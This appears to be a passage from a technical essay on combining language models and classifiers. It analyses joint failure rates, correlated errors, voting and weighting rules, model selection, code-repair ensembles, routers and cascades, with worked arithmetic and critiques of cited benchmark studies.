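The claims that failed are therefore the measured excess over the copula, its growth with the number of models, its apparent recurrence in programming, and the effect of answer format. The proofs, apart from one faulty step, still hold because they never relied on these measurements. But Chen's data no longer provide a clear example of inputs that every model gets wrong. The copula still closely matched the medical-exam data in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* in all six combinations of run and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are).

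The audited zeros are also weaker evidence of independence than they look. β can't exceed the error rate of the best model, which is 1.2% on the audited MATH-500 data. All 67 models could therefore have failed together on only four questions, so the count would have been near zero even if their errors were strongly dependent. GPQA allows a higher β, since the best model missed 15.4% of the multiple-choice questions in June, but with no joint failures among only 54 questions, the exact 95% interval for β still extends to 6.6%.

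β also depends on the size of the group. Adding a model can lower β but never raise it, because the new model may solve a question that defeated the others. A β of zero for 67 models means that every question had at least one model that answered it correctly, but three models picked from the 67 could still fail together. Three that include the best model could do so on at most four of the 330 audited questions, while three of the weakest might do so far more often.

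### Counts from law and medicine

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on the Colombian legal system. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the items, so the joint failure rate β was 1.6%. If the models' errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on only about one item in a million, even if each model were wrong on 40% of the items.

The best single model had an accuracy of 90.5%, so it was wrong on 9.5% of the items. About one in six of those errors were on items that every other model also got wrong. When models failed on the same item, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes this to shared misconceptions, often prompted by an attractive but wrong option. That explanation is reasonable, but Chen's audit is a reason to check the answer key for the items that no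 model got right.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) studies ensembles of only three models, which are closer to what somebody might deploy. It counts "synchronized failures", questions on which all three models give the same incorrect answer. The average across ensembles was 5.9 (presumably per cent) when the models answered from memory and 6.5 when they also received retrieved documents. The ensemble labelled "Frontier" had a figure of 9.0 with documents.

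These figures are lower limits on β, because three models can also be wrong with three different answers. A majority vote cannot correct the answer when all three models are wrong, and a unanimous answer may give a clinician false confidence. Many of the ensembles' high-risk errors were unanimous. With retrieval, a misleading document could lead all three models to the same mistake, but an average difference of 0.6 is too small to establish that this happened.

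β falls as the group grows, but comparing the clinical 5.9, the legal 1.6% and Chen's audited zero is a poor way to estimate by how much, because the questions, models and definitions of failure all differ.

### Hard questions or shared causes

Models can fail together because the questions are hard or because something specific misled them all, and a count of joint failures doesn't show which. Two working papers from the research site Future Shock try to separate these explanations. Future Shock published both itself. It marks the second as not peer reviewed, and there is no sign that the first was either.

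Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, began with existing results for 395 models on 27,842 test items. The first step was a measure of agreement adjusted for chance, which is zero when two models' failures overlap no more than their individual failure rates would suggest. The median over pairs was 0.498. The next step was to remove the effect of difficulty with a two-parameter item-response model, a standard tool in educational testing. In its usual form,

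probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(q − d))),

where q is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and g controls how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Subtracting this probability from the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, leaves a residual. If two models still tend to fail on the same items after this adjustment, their residuals are positively correlated. The median correlation was −0.018.

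Zinner concludes that shared difficulty can explain most of the overlap, without a hidden defect common to all the models. The drop from 0.498 to −0.018 is not a drop in a single quantity, because the first number measures agreement and the second is a correlation of residuals, which is on a different scale. The data were also limited, since only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, had enough items in common to compare.

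A residual correlation near zero doesn't imply that joint failures are rare. We would expect the same result if shared difficulty were the only source of dependence, and joint failures caused by difficulty harm an ensemble as much as any others.

The adjustment also can't detect a cause that affects every model, because it estimates an item's difficulty from the models' own answers. If an item has a wrong answer key, or if every model has learned the same misconception about it, nearly all of them fail and the item counts as very difficult. This would probably have happened to the defective questions in Chen's June data. The residuals are better at revealing causes that only some models share, though a median can still hide a few closely related pairs, such as text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3.

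Zinner then put 1,500 new items to ten fixed models, which avoided the problem of missing overlap. After adjustment for difficulty, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.093. (Zinner labels this figure β, but it is a measure of residual dependence and not a joint failure rate.)

The models' developers were a poor guide to which models failed alike. Zinner grouped the models by their failures and compared the groups with their developers, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for a chance one. It was 0.012 in the large dataset and −0.071 in the panel of ten. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that sharing a company raises agreement by a few points, because sorting models into groups can easily hide an effect that small. Zinner adds that the result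 doesn't make the developer irrelevant. Both studies suggest that buying models from three companies is a weak guarantee of different errors.

Researchers can study common causes most easily by creating them. In one stress test, Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions, which increased joint failure 4.3-fold (interval 3.4 to 5.9). A milder intervention, giving every model the same recoverable error, had no clear effect on a current panel, but with only 100 items, the intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate change.

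A larger experiment followed in September. Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, gave eight deployed models tasks that contained a deliberate error. The tasks covered arithmetic, constraints, extracting information and calling software tools. Each task had a pool of possible errors. In one condition all eight models received the same error from the pool, and in the other each received its own random draw from it, so only the sharing differed. To succeed, a model had to return the exact repair in a prescribed form. Many models failed this test, some despite giving a correct final answer.

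| Result over 1,677 sets of tasks | Separate draws | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that failed | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of the eight failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight failed | 4.59% (77) | 6.98% (117) |

The average failure rate rose only slightly, from 59.23% to 59.91%, and the interval for the change (−0.12 to 1.45 percentage points) includes zero. But the joint failure rate rose by about half, or 2.39 points (interval 0.95 to 3.82). The small change in the average can't account for this rise, because under independence it would raise the upper limit on the joint failure rate only from 1.5% to 1.7%. The share of tasks on which at least half the models failed fell slightly, so a shared error did not make every kind of group failure more common.

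These comparisons came after the planned analysis, and their intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. The planned analysis took the variance, across tasks, of the share of models that failed, divided it by the variance expected if the models' failures were uncorrelated, and compared this ratio between the two conditions. For exact repairs, the ratio was 12.9% higher when the models shared an error, with an interval from 6.0% to 20.3%. For failing to notice the error and for getting the final answer wrong, the intervals included zero change.

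Even the result for exact repairs did not meet the study's own criteria for confirmation. Zinner reports that the analysis gave every task equal weight, although the protocol required equal weight for each category of task. The study also skipped a check that the protocol required before data collection, and it would have failed that check. The result is best read as a promising observation about eight particular models and one artificial kind of error.

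Pairwise measurements might still have given some warning. The planned analysis compared variances, so the higher ratio means that the models' failures also became more correlated in pairs, at least on average. A developer who tracked only the average failure rate would have seen almost no change. Tracking pairs would have revealed some increase in dependence, but not that joint failures of all eight models had risen from 77 to 117.

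## When a combination beats the best single model

A selection rule always outputs one member's answer, so it is wrong whenever all members are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the probability that all members are wrong. A perfect selector reaches this limit.

If the best single model has error rate e*, its accuracy is 1 − e*, and subtracting that from the ceiling gives

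available gain = (1 − β) − (1 − e*) = e* − β.

In Chen's June data for MATH-500, the available gain appeared to be 11.2 points (16.4% − 5.2%). The audited figures in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* reduce it to 1.2 points, so grading errors had inflated the available gain as well as β.

A low joint failure rate β leaves room for a combination to beat the best single model, but does not guarantee that one will. For example, adding two members to any ensemble of safety classifiers, one that flags every message and one that flags none, would reduce β to zero and raise the ceiling on accuracy to 100%, because one of the two is always right. But each gives the same output for every message, so they add no information, and no combining rule can do better with them than without them.

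Multiple-choice tests have a milder version of this problem. In Chen's June data on GPQA-Diamond, the available gain was 15.4 points, but some of those points probably come from weak models' lucky guesses, which a real selector could not recognise.

### Combinations that can exceed the ceiling

The proof covers only rules that repeat some member's answer. A rule based on the pattern of answers can be right when every member is wrong, even with just two labels. Chen's coin-toss example is an extreme case. Its classifiers A, B and C are each wrong half the time, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. In the version with a β of 25%, either one classifier or all three are wrong on every message. A harmful message therefore gets two flags or none, and an acceptable one gets one flag or three. The rule "flag if the number of flags is even" is always right, while selection rules can be right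 on at most 75% of messages.

In the version with a β of zero, either no members are wrong or exactly two are, so flagging a message when an odd number of members flag it is always correct. A majority vote of the same three members is wrong on 75% of messages. No real classifiers behave like this, but the example shows how much the best rule depends on the joint distribution of the errors.

Averaging the classifiers' scores is a more practical way past the ceiling. Suppose three classifiers each flag a message if they put the probability of harm above 50%. A harmful message that all three score at 45% gets past all of them, but a rule that flags whenever the average exceeds 40% would catch it. The lower threshold will also produce more false alarms, so the rule is not necessarily better overall.

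A language model that reads the members' answers and writes a new one isn't a selection rule either. Its error rate can be lower than β, because it may combine the sound parts of several wrong answers into a right one. It may also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so its error rate can be higher than that of the best member.

### One strong member and two weaker ones

A combination rule's accuracy gain over the best single model is the share of inputs on which it corrects that model's error minus the share on which it overturns that model's right answer. A majority vote of three corrects the best model's error when both other models are right and overturns its right answer when both are wrong.

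Suppose classifier A is right on 95% of inputs, B and C are each right on 80%, and all three err independently. A majority vote corrects A on 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2% of inputs, and wrongly overrules it on 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.8%. The vote therefore errs on 5.6% of inputs, compared with 5% for A alone. All three are wrong on only 0.2%, so a perfect selector, which picks a correct classifier whenever there is one, would be 4.8 percentage points more accurate than A.

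An obvious repair is to give A more weight. The right weights under independence follow from the rule that picks the more probable label given the votes. If both labels are equally common, and a member has the same error rate e on each, its vote multiplies the odds in favour of its label by (1 − e)/e. Independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add, and each member's weight should be

w = ln( (1 − e)/e ).

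This gives A a weight of ln 19, or 2.94, and B and C a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, each. B and C together have 2.77, less than A alone. The best possible weighted vote therefore always matches A and errs on 5% of inputs, which avoids the loss but gains nothing from B and C.

With two more independent members of 80% accuracy, the picture changes.

| Rule | Error rate, one member at 95% and two at 80% | Error rate, one at 95% and four at 80% |
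|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 5% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Vote with log-odds weights | 5% | 3.1% |
| Perfect selector | 0.2% | 0.008% |

The weighted vote of the five classifiers matches A's prediction unless the other four all disagree with it. Even an unweighted majority vote now beats A, because the four weaker classifiers together provide more independent evidence than A does.

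Two members would also be enough if they were slightly more accurate. Letting B and C overrule A when they both disagree with it lowers the error rate if their two weights add up to more than 2.94, which happens when each is right more than 81.3% of the time. At 82%, a majority vote is wrong on 4.7% of inputs.

These weights depend on assumptions that often fail. If harmful messages are rarer than acceptable ones, the rule has to add the logarithm of the odds that a message is harmful before anyone votes. With 5% harmful messages that term is −2.94, which exactly cancels a flag from A. A message that A flags is then as likely to be acceptable as harmful, and the votes of B and C decide. (The rule minimises the number of errors, so it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.)

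Dependence does more damage, and it can't be detected from individual accuracies alone. If B and C are each right 85% of the time, the formula gives them weights of 1.73 each, or 3.47 together, enough to outvote A. But if B and C always give the same answer, the second adds no evidence. The weighted vote then follows the pair on every input and errs 15% of the time, three times as often as A.

### Better than chance is not enough

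Zhu shows that voting does not always improve a collection of classifiers, even when each one beats random guessing and their errors are nearly independent. Suppose each member catches 45% of harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 5% of acceptable ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, a member errs 30% of the time, which is better than a coin toss. But each member misses more than half of the harmful messages, so a majority vote usually misses them too. With independent errors, a majority of three catches 42.5% of harmful messages and a majority of 101 catches about 16%. A large enough group flags almost nothing and is wrong on about half the test.

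Zhu compares the majority vote with a typical member rather than the best one, and assumes many members, equally common labels and limited correlation. Under those conditions, voting helps only if members on average catch at least 50% of harmful inputs and flag at most 50% of acceptable ones. Guardrails can fall short of this. For example, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful inputs in *Safety-Flag*.

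The result doesn't contradict Robert Schapire's 1990 proof that barely adequate classifiers can be combined into an accurate one. As Zhu points out, Schapire's method trains the members one after another, and a simple majority vote doesn't achieve the same result. In the 45% example, a simpler remedy is to flag a message if at least a quarter of the members do. A quarter lies between 5% and 45%, so a large group with independent errors would be right on nearly every message of either kind.

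Tumer and Ghosh warn that one poor classifier can corrupt an average of scores, and that good weights for a weighted average can be hard to find. They therefore also analyse order statistics, such as the median score, which a single extreme score can't move far. With three classifiers and two labels, the median is above 50% exactly when at least two of the scores are, so taking the median is equivalent to a majority vote.

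Voting is therefore most promising when the members are of similar quality, are each usually right on both kinds of input, and make their errors on different inputs. The last condition has led many people to measure diversity and build ensembles that maximize it. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested this approach in 2003 by comparing ten diversity measures, four of them pairwise, including the error correlation and the double fault, and six that describe the whole group. They found proven links between diversity and accuracy in special cases, but their experiments made them doubt that the measures help much in building real ensembles.

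A diversity score that ignores accuracy can miss an increase in an ensemble's error rate. Suppose three classifiers with accuracies of 95%, 80% and 80% make independent errors and vote by majority. Replacing the 95% classifier with a third 80% classifier, whose errors are also independent, would raise the majority's error rate from 5.6% to 10.4%, but every pairwise error correlation would remain zero.

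### Why larger groups stop improving

Correlation also limits how much a group can gain by growing. Suppose that each of n members flags a harmful message with probability p, and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ on such messages. The variance of the share of members that flag is then

ρ · p(1 − p) + (1 − ρ) · p(1 − p)/n.

As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the first stays constant, so a vote among very many members can still go wrong, however good they are individually. Zhu thinks this equal correlation may be more realistic than the cases the theorem covers, in which most pairs are nearly uncorrelated.

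*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* calculates the resulting minimum for the single-factor Gaussian copula. In any model of shared difficulty, the share of members that err on an input approaches the input's difficulty θ as the group grows. A majority vote of a very large group therefore fails on the inputs with θ above one half. Under the copula, those are the inputs whose common factor U lies below τ/√ρₜ, where ρₜ is the tetrachoric correlation and τ the threshold for an error. This gives

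lowest error rate = Φ(τ/√ρₜ), with τ = Φ⁻¹(e).

For members with a 10% error rate, τ is −1.28. With a tetrachoric correlation of 0.5, the threshold for U is −1.28/0.71, or −1.81. A standard normal variable falls below that about 3.5% of the time, so adding members can't reduce the vote's error rate below this level. The limit is 0.5% at a correlation of 0.25 and 8.8% at 0.9, which is hardly better than the 10% error rate of a single member.

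A better combination rule would not help, because the theorem covers the best possible use of the members' predicted labels, provided that both labels are equally common and the errors don't depend on the true label. Within the model, only more accurate members or members with less correlated errors would help.

The limit depends on the copula, however. In the running example, every classifier errs on 10% of inputs and every pair errs together on 4%, but the limit differs considerably between the models of difficulty from earlier sections.

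| Model of difficulty | Majority error, three members | Majority error, very large group | Perfect selector's error, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of inputs at 40%, the rest at 0 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Beta-distributed difficulty | 7.6% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Gaussian copula | 7.4% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Common shock | 4.8% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The model in the first row is the worst for a vote of three and the best for a vote of thousands. No input there has a difficulty above 40%, so the majority is always right in a large enough group. Under the beta and Gaussian models, the perfect selector's error rate falls to zero as the group grows, while the vote's stays above 5%. The vote fails on the hardest inputs because most members are wrong, and the vote count doesn't show when the minority is right.

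Averaging scores has a similar limit. The formula from Tumer and Ghosh given earlier assumes unbiased members. If the members' decision boundaries also have systematic offsets, these add an error that depends on the average offset. Averaging reduces this added error if the offsets point in different directions, but not if they all point in the same direction.

### Choosing members by what they add

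If each member costs money and adding more soon stops helping, a developer needs a way to pick a few good ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows that choosing the most accurate models is optimal when their errors are independent. When errors are dependent, it proposes choosing the set whose votes have the most mutual information with the correct label. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally common labels, a perfect classifier provides one bit and a coin toss provides none.

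Searching every possible set is impractical for a large pool, so the method is greedy. It starts with the most informative model and at each step adds the one whose vote provides the most new information given the votes already chosen. If the pattern of errors doesn't depend on the label, the new information from model j, given a chosen set S, is

I(Y; X_j) − I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S).

Here I is mutual information, Y is the correct label, the X's are votes and the E's are error records. The new model's accuracy counts in its favour, and any overlap between its votes and those of the set counts against it. Surprisingly, dependence between the errors, the last term, also counts in its favour.

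An example shows why the error term is needed. Suppose S contains one model with a 10% error rate. A second model with the same error rate but independent errors scores 0.53 bits for accuracy and loses 0.32 because the two usually agree, so it adds 0.21. An exact copy of the first model also scores 0.53 but loses a full bit for the overlap, which leaves −0.47. Since a copy neither adds nor removes information, the total should be zero, and the error term makes up the difference.

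Without that term, the score penalizes strong models for agreeing, even when they agree because both are right. mRMR, a standard criterion for choosing input variables, omits the term. When *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tried mRMR on the twelve language models and 8,366 medical items described earlier, the third model selected in one run was GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked eleventh with an accuracy of 66.8%. The greedy method chose Qwen3-235b, which had an accuracy of 77.4%.

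These tests used a random 80% of the items to estimate the probability of each label given each pattern of votes, and the other 20% to measure the error. The figures are averages over five splits, three temperatures and two runs.

| Test | Greedy choice | Most accurate models | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical items, five members | 16.3% | 17.0% | – |
| MMLU, four members | 14.4% | 15.0% | – |
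| MMLU, six members | 14.1% | 14.9% | – |
| MMLU, all 13 members | – | – | 17.1% |

MMLU is a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects, which the study also turned into true-or-false items. Choosing models by accuracy alone worked poorly. For the medical items, this method selected four OpenAI models, which had tetrachoric correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with each other, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers. Combined, the five most accurate models erred on 17.0% of items, while the best of them alone, GPT-5-chat, erred on 16.9% in one of the runs.

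The greedy choice beat the best model only slightly, gaining about 0.6 points on the medical items with five times as many queries and about 0.9 points on MMLU with six times as many. GPT-4.1 alone erred on 15.0% of the MMLU items. On a third test, film reviews, every model was right on 91% to 96% of items and the average correlation was 0.90, so there was little to gain from combining them.

Combining all 13 models on MMLU worked worse than using GPT-4.1 alone. In theory, extra votes can't hurt because the best rule for combining them can give them no weight, but a developer has to estimate that rule from data. Thirteen votes can form 8,192 patterns, and the study had 8,000 items for learning what each pattern means. Many patterns occurred rarely or never, so the estimates were noisy.

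The greedy search can also, in principle, miss a useful combination. In the coin-toss example, any one or two of the votes provide no information about the label, but all three together determine it. A method that adds one model at a time would have no basis for selecting any of them. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, and the results on MMLU suggest that noisy estimates are the bigger problem.

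### Voting among language models

Chen's June paper tests the simplest way of combining models, an unweighted majority vote. It compares the vote of each of the 455 possible groups of three from fifteen language models with the group's best member. On the hard questions, the vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best member. On an easier mix, where most models did well, it was two points less accurate.

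Large differences in quality between members can easily produce losses of that size. If three independent members are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time, a majority vote errs on 18.4% of inputs, which is 13.4 percentage points worse than the best member. Chen also checked whether groups with less correlated errors voted better, after allowing for accuracy. The estimate was in that direction, but its interval ran from clearly negative to clearly positive, so the data don't settle the question.

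These figures are from June, and the September revision does not restate them. Defective grading affected much of the June data. If no model could match a question's reference answer, the question was marked wrong for both the vote and the best member, so the difference between them did not change. Grading errors that affected only some models could increase or decrease the difference. The direction of the result is still believable because it agrees with the arithmetic and with what others have found.

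Wenzhe Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about combinations that write new answers. In a mixture of agents, several models draft an answer and another model turns the drafts into a final one. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), they proposed Self-MoA, which samples all the drafts from a single strong model. It often did better than a mixture of different models. Adding other models increases variety but usually means adding weaker ones, and in many of their tests the loss in average quality outweighed the gain in variety.

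In June, Chen tested the case of equal quality with six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%, comparing groups of different models with the same number of repeated samples from the best one. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated samples and 0.42 between different models. With three answers on each side, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Chen split the samples in 60 different ways, and the mixed group's advantage ranged from one to five points.

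The 60 splits reuse the same questions and answers, so they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but they don't show that it would recur with new questions. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the advantage was two points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit of diversity at equal quality as supported in one setting, which seems about right for unrevised June data. The mixed group was compared with repeated samples of the best model, so the comparison doesn't measure its advantage over a single answer.

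A group that uses three times as much computation as its best member should be compared with what that member could do with the same amount. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, applies this principle in an experiment that gives groups of agents and a strong single agent the same prompts, tools and amount of computation.

### Ten attempts instead of one answer

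In programming, tests can check the answers, so we can measure how much of the available gain a practical method achieves. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2026) tested ten fairly small language models from five families on three sets of programming problems. The hardest set consists of 525 single-function bugs from Defects4J, a larger collection of bugs in big Java projects. Each model produced ten candidate programs per problem, and a selection method chose ten from the resulting pool of 100. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten chosen programs passed its tests.

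The best model solved 112 of the bugs, while at least one model in the pool solved 205, or 83% more. No model solved the other 320, so the joint failure rate, β, is 61%. The best model's error rate is 79%, so a good selector could gain up to 18 points despite the high β. The audited MATH-500 data had no joint failures, but there was little to gain. The possible gain is the best model's error rate minus β, so β alone doesn't show how large it is.

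The methods for choosing ten candidates gave very different results on Defects4J.

| Method for all ten models | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 112 |
| First candidate from each model | 97 |
| Candidates most similar to the rest of the pool | 22 to 25 |
| Candidates least similar to the rest of the pool | 125 to 129 |
| Candidates as different from each other as possible | 152 to 167 |
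| Perfect selector | 205 |

Taking one candidate from each model solved fewer bugs than the best model did alone, because nine of the ten candidates came from weaker models. Choosing the candidates most similar to the rest, the closest thing to a vote among programs, performed very badly. Models often produce similar programs that are wrong in the same way, which Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call the popularity trap. Candidates that resemble the rest also resemble each other, so a developer who picks ten of them is effectively making one attempt.

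The successful method started with the candidates that had the highest and lowest scores, then repeatedly added the one most different from those already chosen. The scores measured either similarity to other programs or the models' confidence, and the choice between them made only a modest difference. The best version solved 167 bugs, or 81% of what the perfect selector would have solved. The best single model solved 112 on its own. Of the 93 additional bugs the perfect selector would have solved, the method solved 55, or 59%.

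The method did better by the same measure with the five smallest models on HumanEval-Java, a set of 164 simpler bugs. The best of these models solved 110, the perfect selector would have solved 132, and the method solved as many as 129, achieving 86% of the available gain. On newly written competition problems, the method made little difference because taking the first candidates from each model solved about as many.

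Combining two models was often enough to beat the better one. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues tried all 45 pairs on Defects4J. When they took an equal share of candidates from each model, 17 pairs solved fewer bugs than their better model did alone, by as many as 15, while the pair that gained most solved 22 more. Choosing candidates for their differences beat the better model in every pair, on all three sets of problems.

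Spreading the candidates out works here because only one of the ten has to succeed and the tests show which one did. (A program that passes the tests may still be wrong in ways they don't cover.) A safety classifier gets only one attempt at each message and has no test to run afterwards. If two of its three members label the message acceptable and the third labels it harmful, one of those labels is correct, but the system still has to decide which.

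## Choosing a model for each query

A system that has to choose between conflicting answers needs evidence about which model is right on each query. A router usually gets this evidence from the query itself. To build a router, a developer runs every model on a set of labelled queries and records which answers are right. An encoder, usually a small language model, turns the text of each query into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A predictor then learns to estimate each model's probability of being right from the embedding. When a new query arrives, the router sends it to the model with the highest estimated probability.

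One of the simplest predictors, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), only looks up past results. It finds, say, the 50 labelled queries whose embeddings are closest to the new query's and counts how many each model answered correctly. If model A got 45 right and model B got 41, kNN sends the new query to A.

Many developers use routers to save money. A router can account for price by subtracting an amount proportional to each model's cost from its estimate for that model, then choosing the model with the highest result. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that this kind of routing is optimal if the estimates are accurate.

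### What a signal is worth

Let Z be the routing signal, meaning whatever the router knows about the query. For any value of Z, each member has some probability of being right, and the router can do no better than choose the member with the highest. Therefore

best possible accuracy = average over Z of the highest P(member j is right | Z).

Without a signal, the developer has to use one member for every query, and the best choice is the one with the highest average accuracy. With a signal Z, a router can choose the member with the highest expected accuracy at each value of Z, and the resulting average accuracy can't be lower than that of the best single member. The two are equal when one member is best, or tied for best, at every value of Z, so a router helps only if the signal changes which member has the highest expected accuracy.

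Suppose there are two equally common types of query. Model A errs on 2% of type 1 and 18% of type 2, and model B does the reverse, so each errs on 10% overall. A router that always identifies the type correctly sends type 1 to A and type 2 to B, and errs on 2%. If it identifies the type correctly only 75% of the time, it errs on 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 18%, or 6%. If the models' errors are independent within each type, both are wrong on 2% × 18%, or 0.36%, of queries, which is the perfect selector's error rate.

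| What the router knows | Error rate | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 10% | 0% |
| The type, with 75% accuracy | 6% | 41% |
| The type, with 90% accuracy | 3.6% | 66% |
| The type, with certainty | 2% | 83% |
| Which model is right on each query | 0.36% | 100% |

A signal can predict errors well and still be useless for routing. If both models erred on 2% of type 1 queries and 18% of type 2 queries, the type would be a good warning of failure, but neither model would ever be the better choice. The error correlation would be 0.07, only slightly higher than the −0.07 in the original example, where routing by type improves accuracy by eight percentage points.

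The correlation isn't reliable even to that extent. If the original example had the same error records but nothing in the queries distinguished type 1 from type 2, no router given only the query could do better than 10%. The error rates, the correlation and β would all be unchanged, and for two models these numbers completely describe the joint distribution of errors. So no statistic calculated from the error records alone, pairwise or otherwise, can show how much of the 9.64-point gap a router could close. That depends on how the errors relate to information available to the router.

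The router also has to learn that relationship from limited data. In the kNN example, A got four more of the 50 neighbouring queries right than B did. Two models with independent errors and the same accuracy of about 86% would differ by four or more roughly three times in ten. If A is slightly better than B on every kind of query, a router that follows such counts will often choose B and be less accurate than A alone.

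### Signals before and after the models run

The text of the query is the easiest signal to obtain because it is available before any model runs. Its topic is less detailed but can be enough if one model is better at law and another at chemistry. Past performance on similar queries can reveal finer differences, but only if the encoder's similarity measure reflects what makes a query hard. Two mathematics problems that differ in a single number have nearly the same embedding, yet a model may solve one and fail the other.

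The models' own outputs contain more information, but the developer has to pay to produce them. A system could choose the most confident member, but that requires all members' confidence scores to be on the same scale. A model that reports 99% confidence in everything would be chosen for nearly every query, however often it was wrong.

Disagreement shows when the choice of model matters. If all members give the same answer, any selection rule has to return it. With two classifiers and two labels, exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so selection can improve accuracy only in those cases. But disagreement alone doesn't show which classifier to trust. It is also expensive to check when the purpose is to save money. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) point out in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* that a system can't use a cheap model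 "whenever it agrees with the expensive one" without running the expensive one every time.

### When a cascade should pass a query on

A cascade uses the cheap model's confidence to decide whether to call a stronger one. Its accuracy is

cheap model's accuracy + s × (strong model's accuracy on the passed queries − cheap model's accuracy on them),

where s is the share of queries that the cascade passes on. Suppose the cheap model is right on 90% of all queries but only 60% of the least confident fifth. If the strong model is right on 80% of that fifth, the cascade's accuracy is 90% + 0.2 × (80% − 60%), or 94%.

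This gain depends on the confidence score ranking the cheap model's errors below its successes. If the score were random, the cheap model would be right on 90% of the passed queries too, so a strong model with 95% accuracy would raise the total only to 91%. The usual measure of the ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 1 means every error ranks below every success, and 0.5 means the score ranks them no better than chance.

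Even with a good ranking, the strong model must be better than the cheap one on the queries it receives. A strong model with 91% accuracy overall could be right on every query that the cheap model keeps but on only 55% of those it passes on. The cascade would then be right on 89%, which is worse than either model alone. This is a practical concern because queries that are hard for the cheap model are likely to be harder than average for the strong one too.

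Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for passing queries from a cheap model to a strong one. The rule passes a query on when the strong model's probability of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than the cost of the extra call, measured in units of accuracy. An ordinary cascade uses only the cheap model's confidence. It achieves the same trade-off between accuracy and cost if ranking queries by the cheap model's probability of being right puts them in the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two models' probabilities. This happens, for example, when the strong model is equally reliable on every query.

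Jitkrittum and colleagues describe several situations where confidence alone works badly. If the second model is a specialist, the cascade may send it queries outside its speciality. If some labels are random, both models perform at chance on those inputs, and the cascade wastes money by passing them on. Confidence scores can also become misleading when the inputs change. To address these problems, they train a small additional model to estimate whether the second model would do better, and they report significant improvements over confidence alone in all these situations.

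If its confidence score were perfect, a cascade would pass on exactly the queries that the first model gets wrong, so its error rate would equal the two models' co-error rate. The co-error rate alone can't be used to predict how close a cascade with a real confidence score will come to this limit.

Chen tested a cascade in June 2026 with GPT-5-nano (74.8% accurate) as the cheap model and Claude Opus 4.8 (92.1%) as the strong one. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the agreement among its answers served as the confidence score, which had an AUC of 0.90. On held-out questions, the cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than a system that sent randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same total cost. In a related test, Chen added noise to the score until its AUC was 0.51, and the advantage fell from 12.1 points to 1.2. This supports the theory about ranking, although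 the figures predate the audit. The comparison with random choice measures cost efficiency and doesn't show that the cascade was more accurate than Opus alone.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* develops an optimal policy that combines the two methods. Chen says this policy is the upper limit missing from the June comparison.

### Routers against the best single model

Chen also tested four routers in June on a pool of 15 models. One, which used word frequencies and the question's subject area, captured 9% of the available gain, with an interval that included zero. The others captured −9%, −127% and 0%. A negative share means the router was less accurate than the best single model, and −127% means it lost more than a perfect selector would have gained. A router can score 0% by sending every query to the best model.

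The questions behind these results included items from MATH-500, where the audit found widespread grading errors. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* gives no corrected figures for the routers. The original figures can't be corrected by arithmetic, because regrading could change the available gain, the best model's accuracy and the router's accuracy. When a grading error marks only some models' correct answers as wrong, it creates a false difference between the models. That difference adds to the apparent gain, but a router may be unable to predict it from the question. The June percentages may therefore be too pessimistic.

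The share is also unstable when the available gain is small. On the audited MATH-500 data for 67 models, the available gain is four of 330 questions, so a router that solved one more or one fewer question than the best model would have a share of 25% or −25%.

Larger benchmarks leave more room for improvement. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tests ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from that benchmark, which can be used to calculate the share of the possible gain that each method captured.

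| Method | Average score | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.79 | −81% |
| RouterDC | 61.33 | −28% |
| Best single model | 68.01 | 0% |
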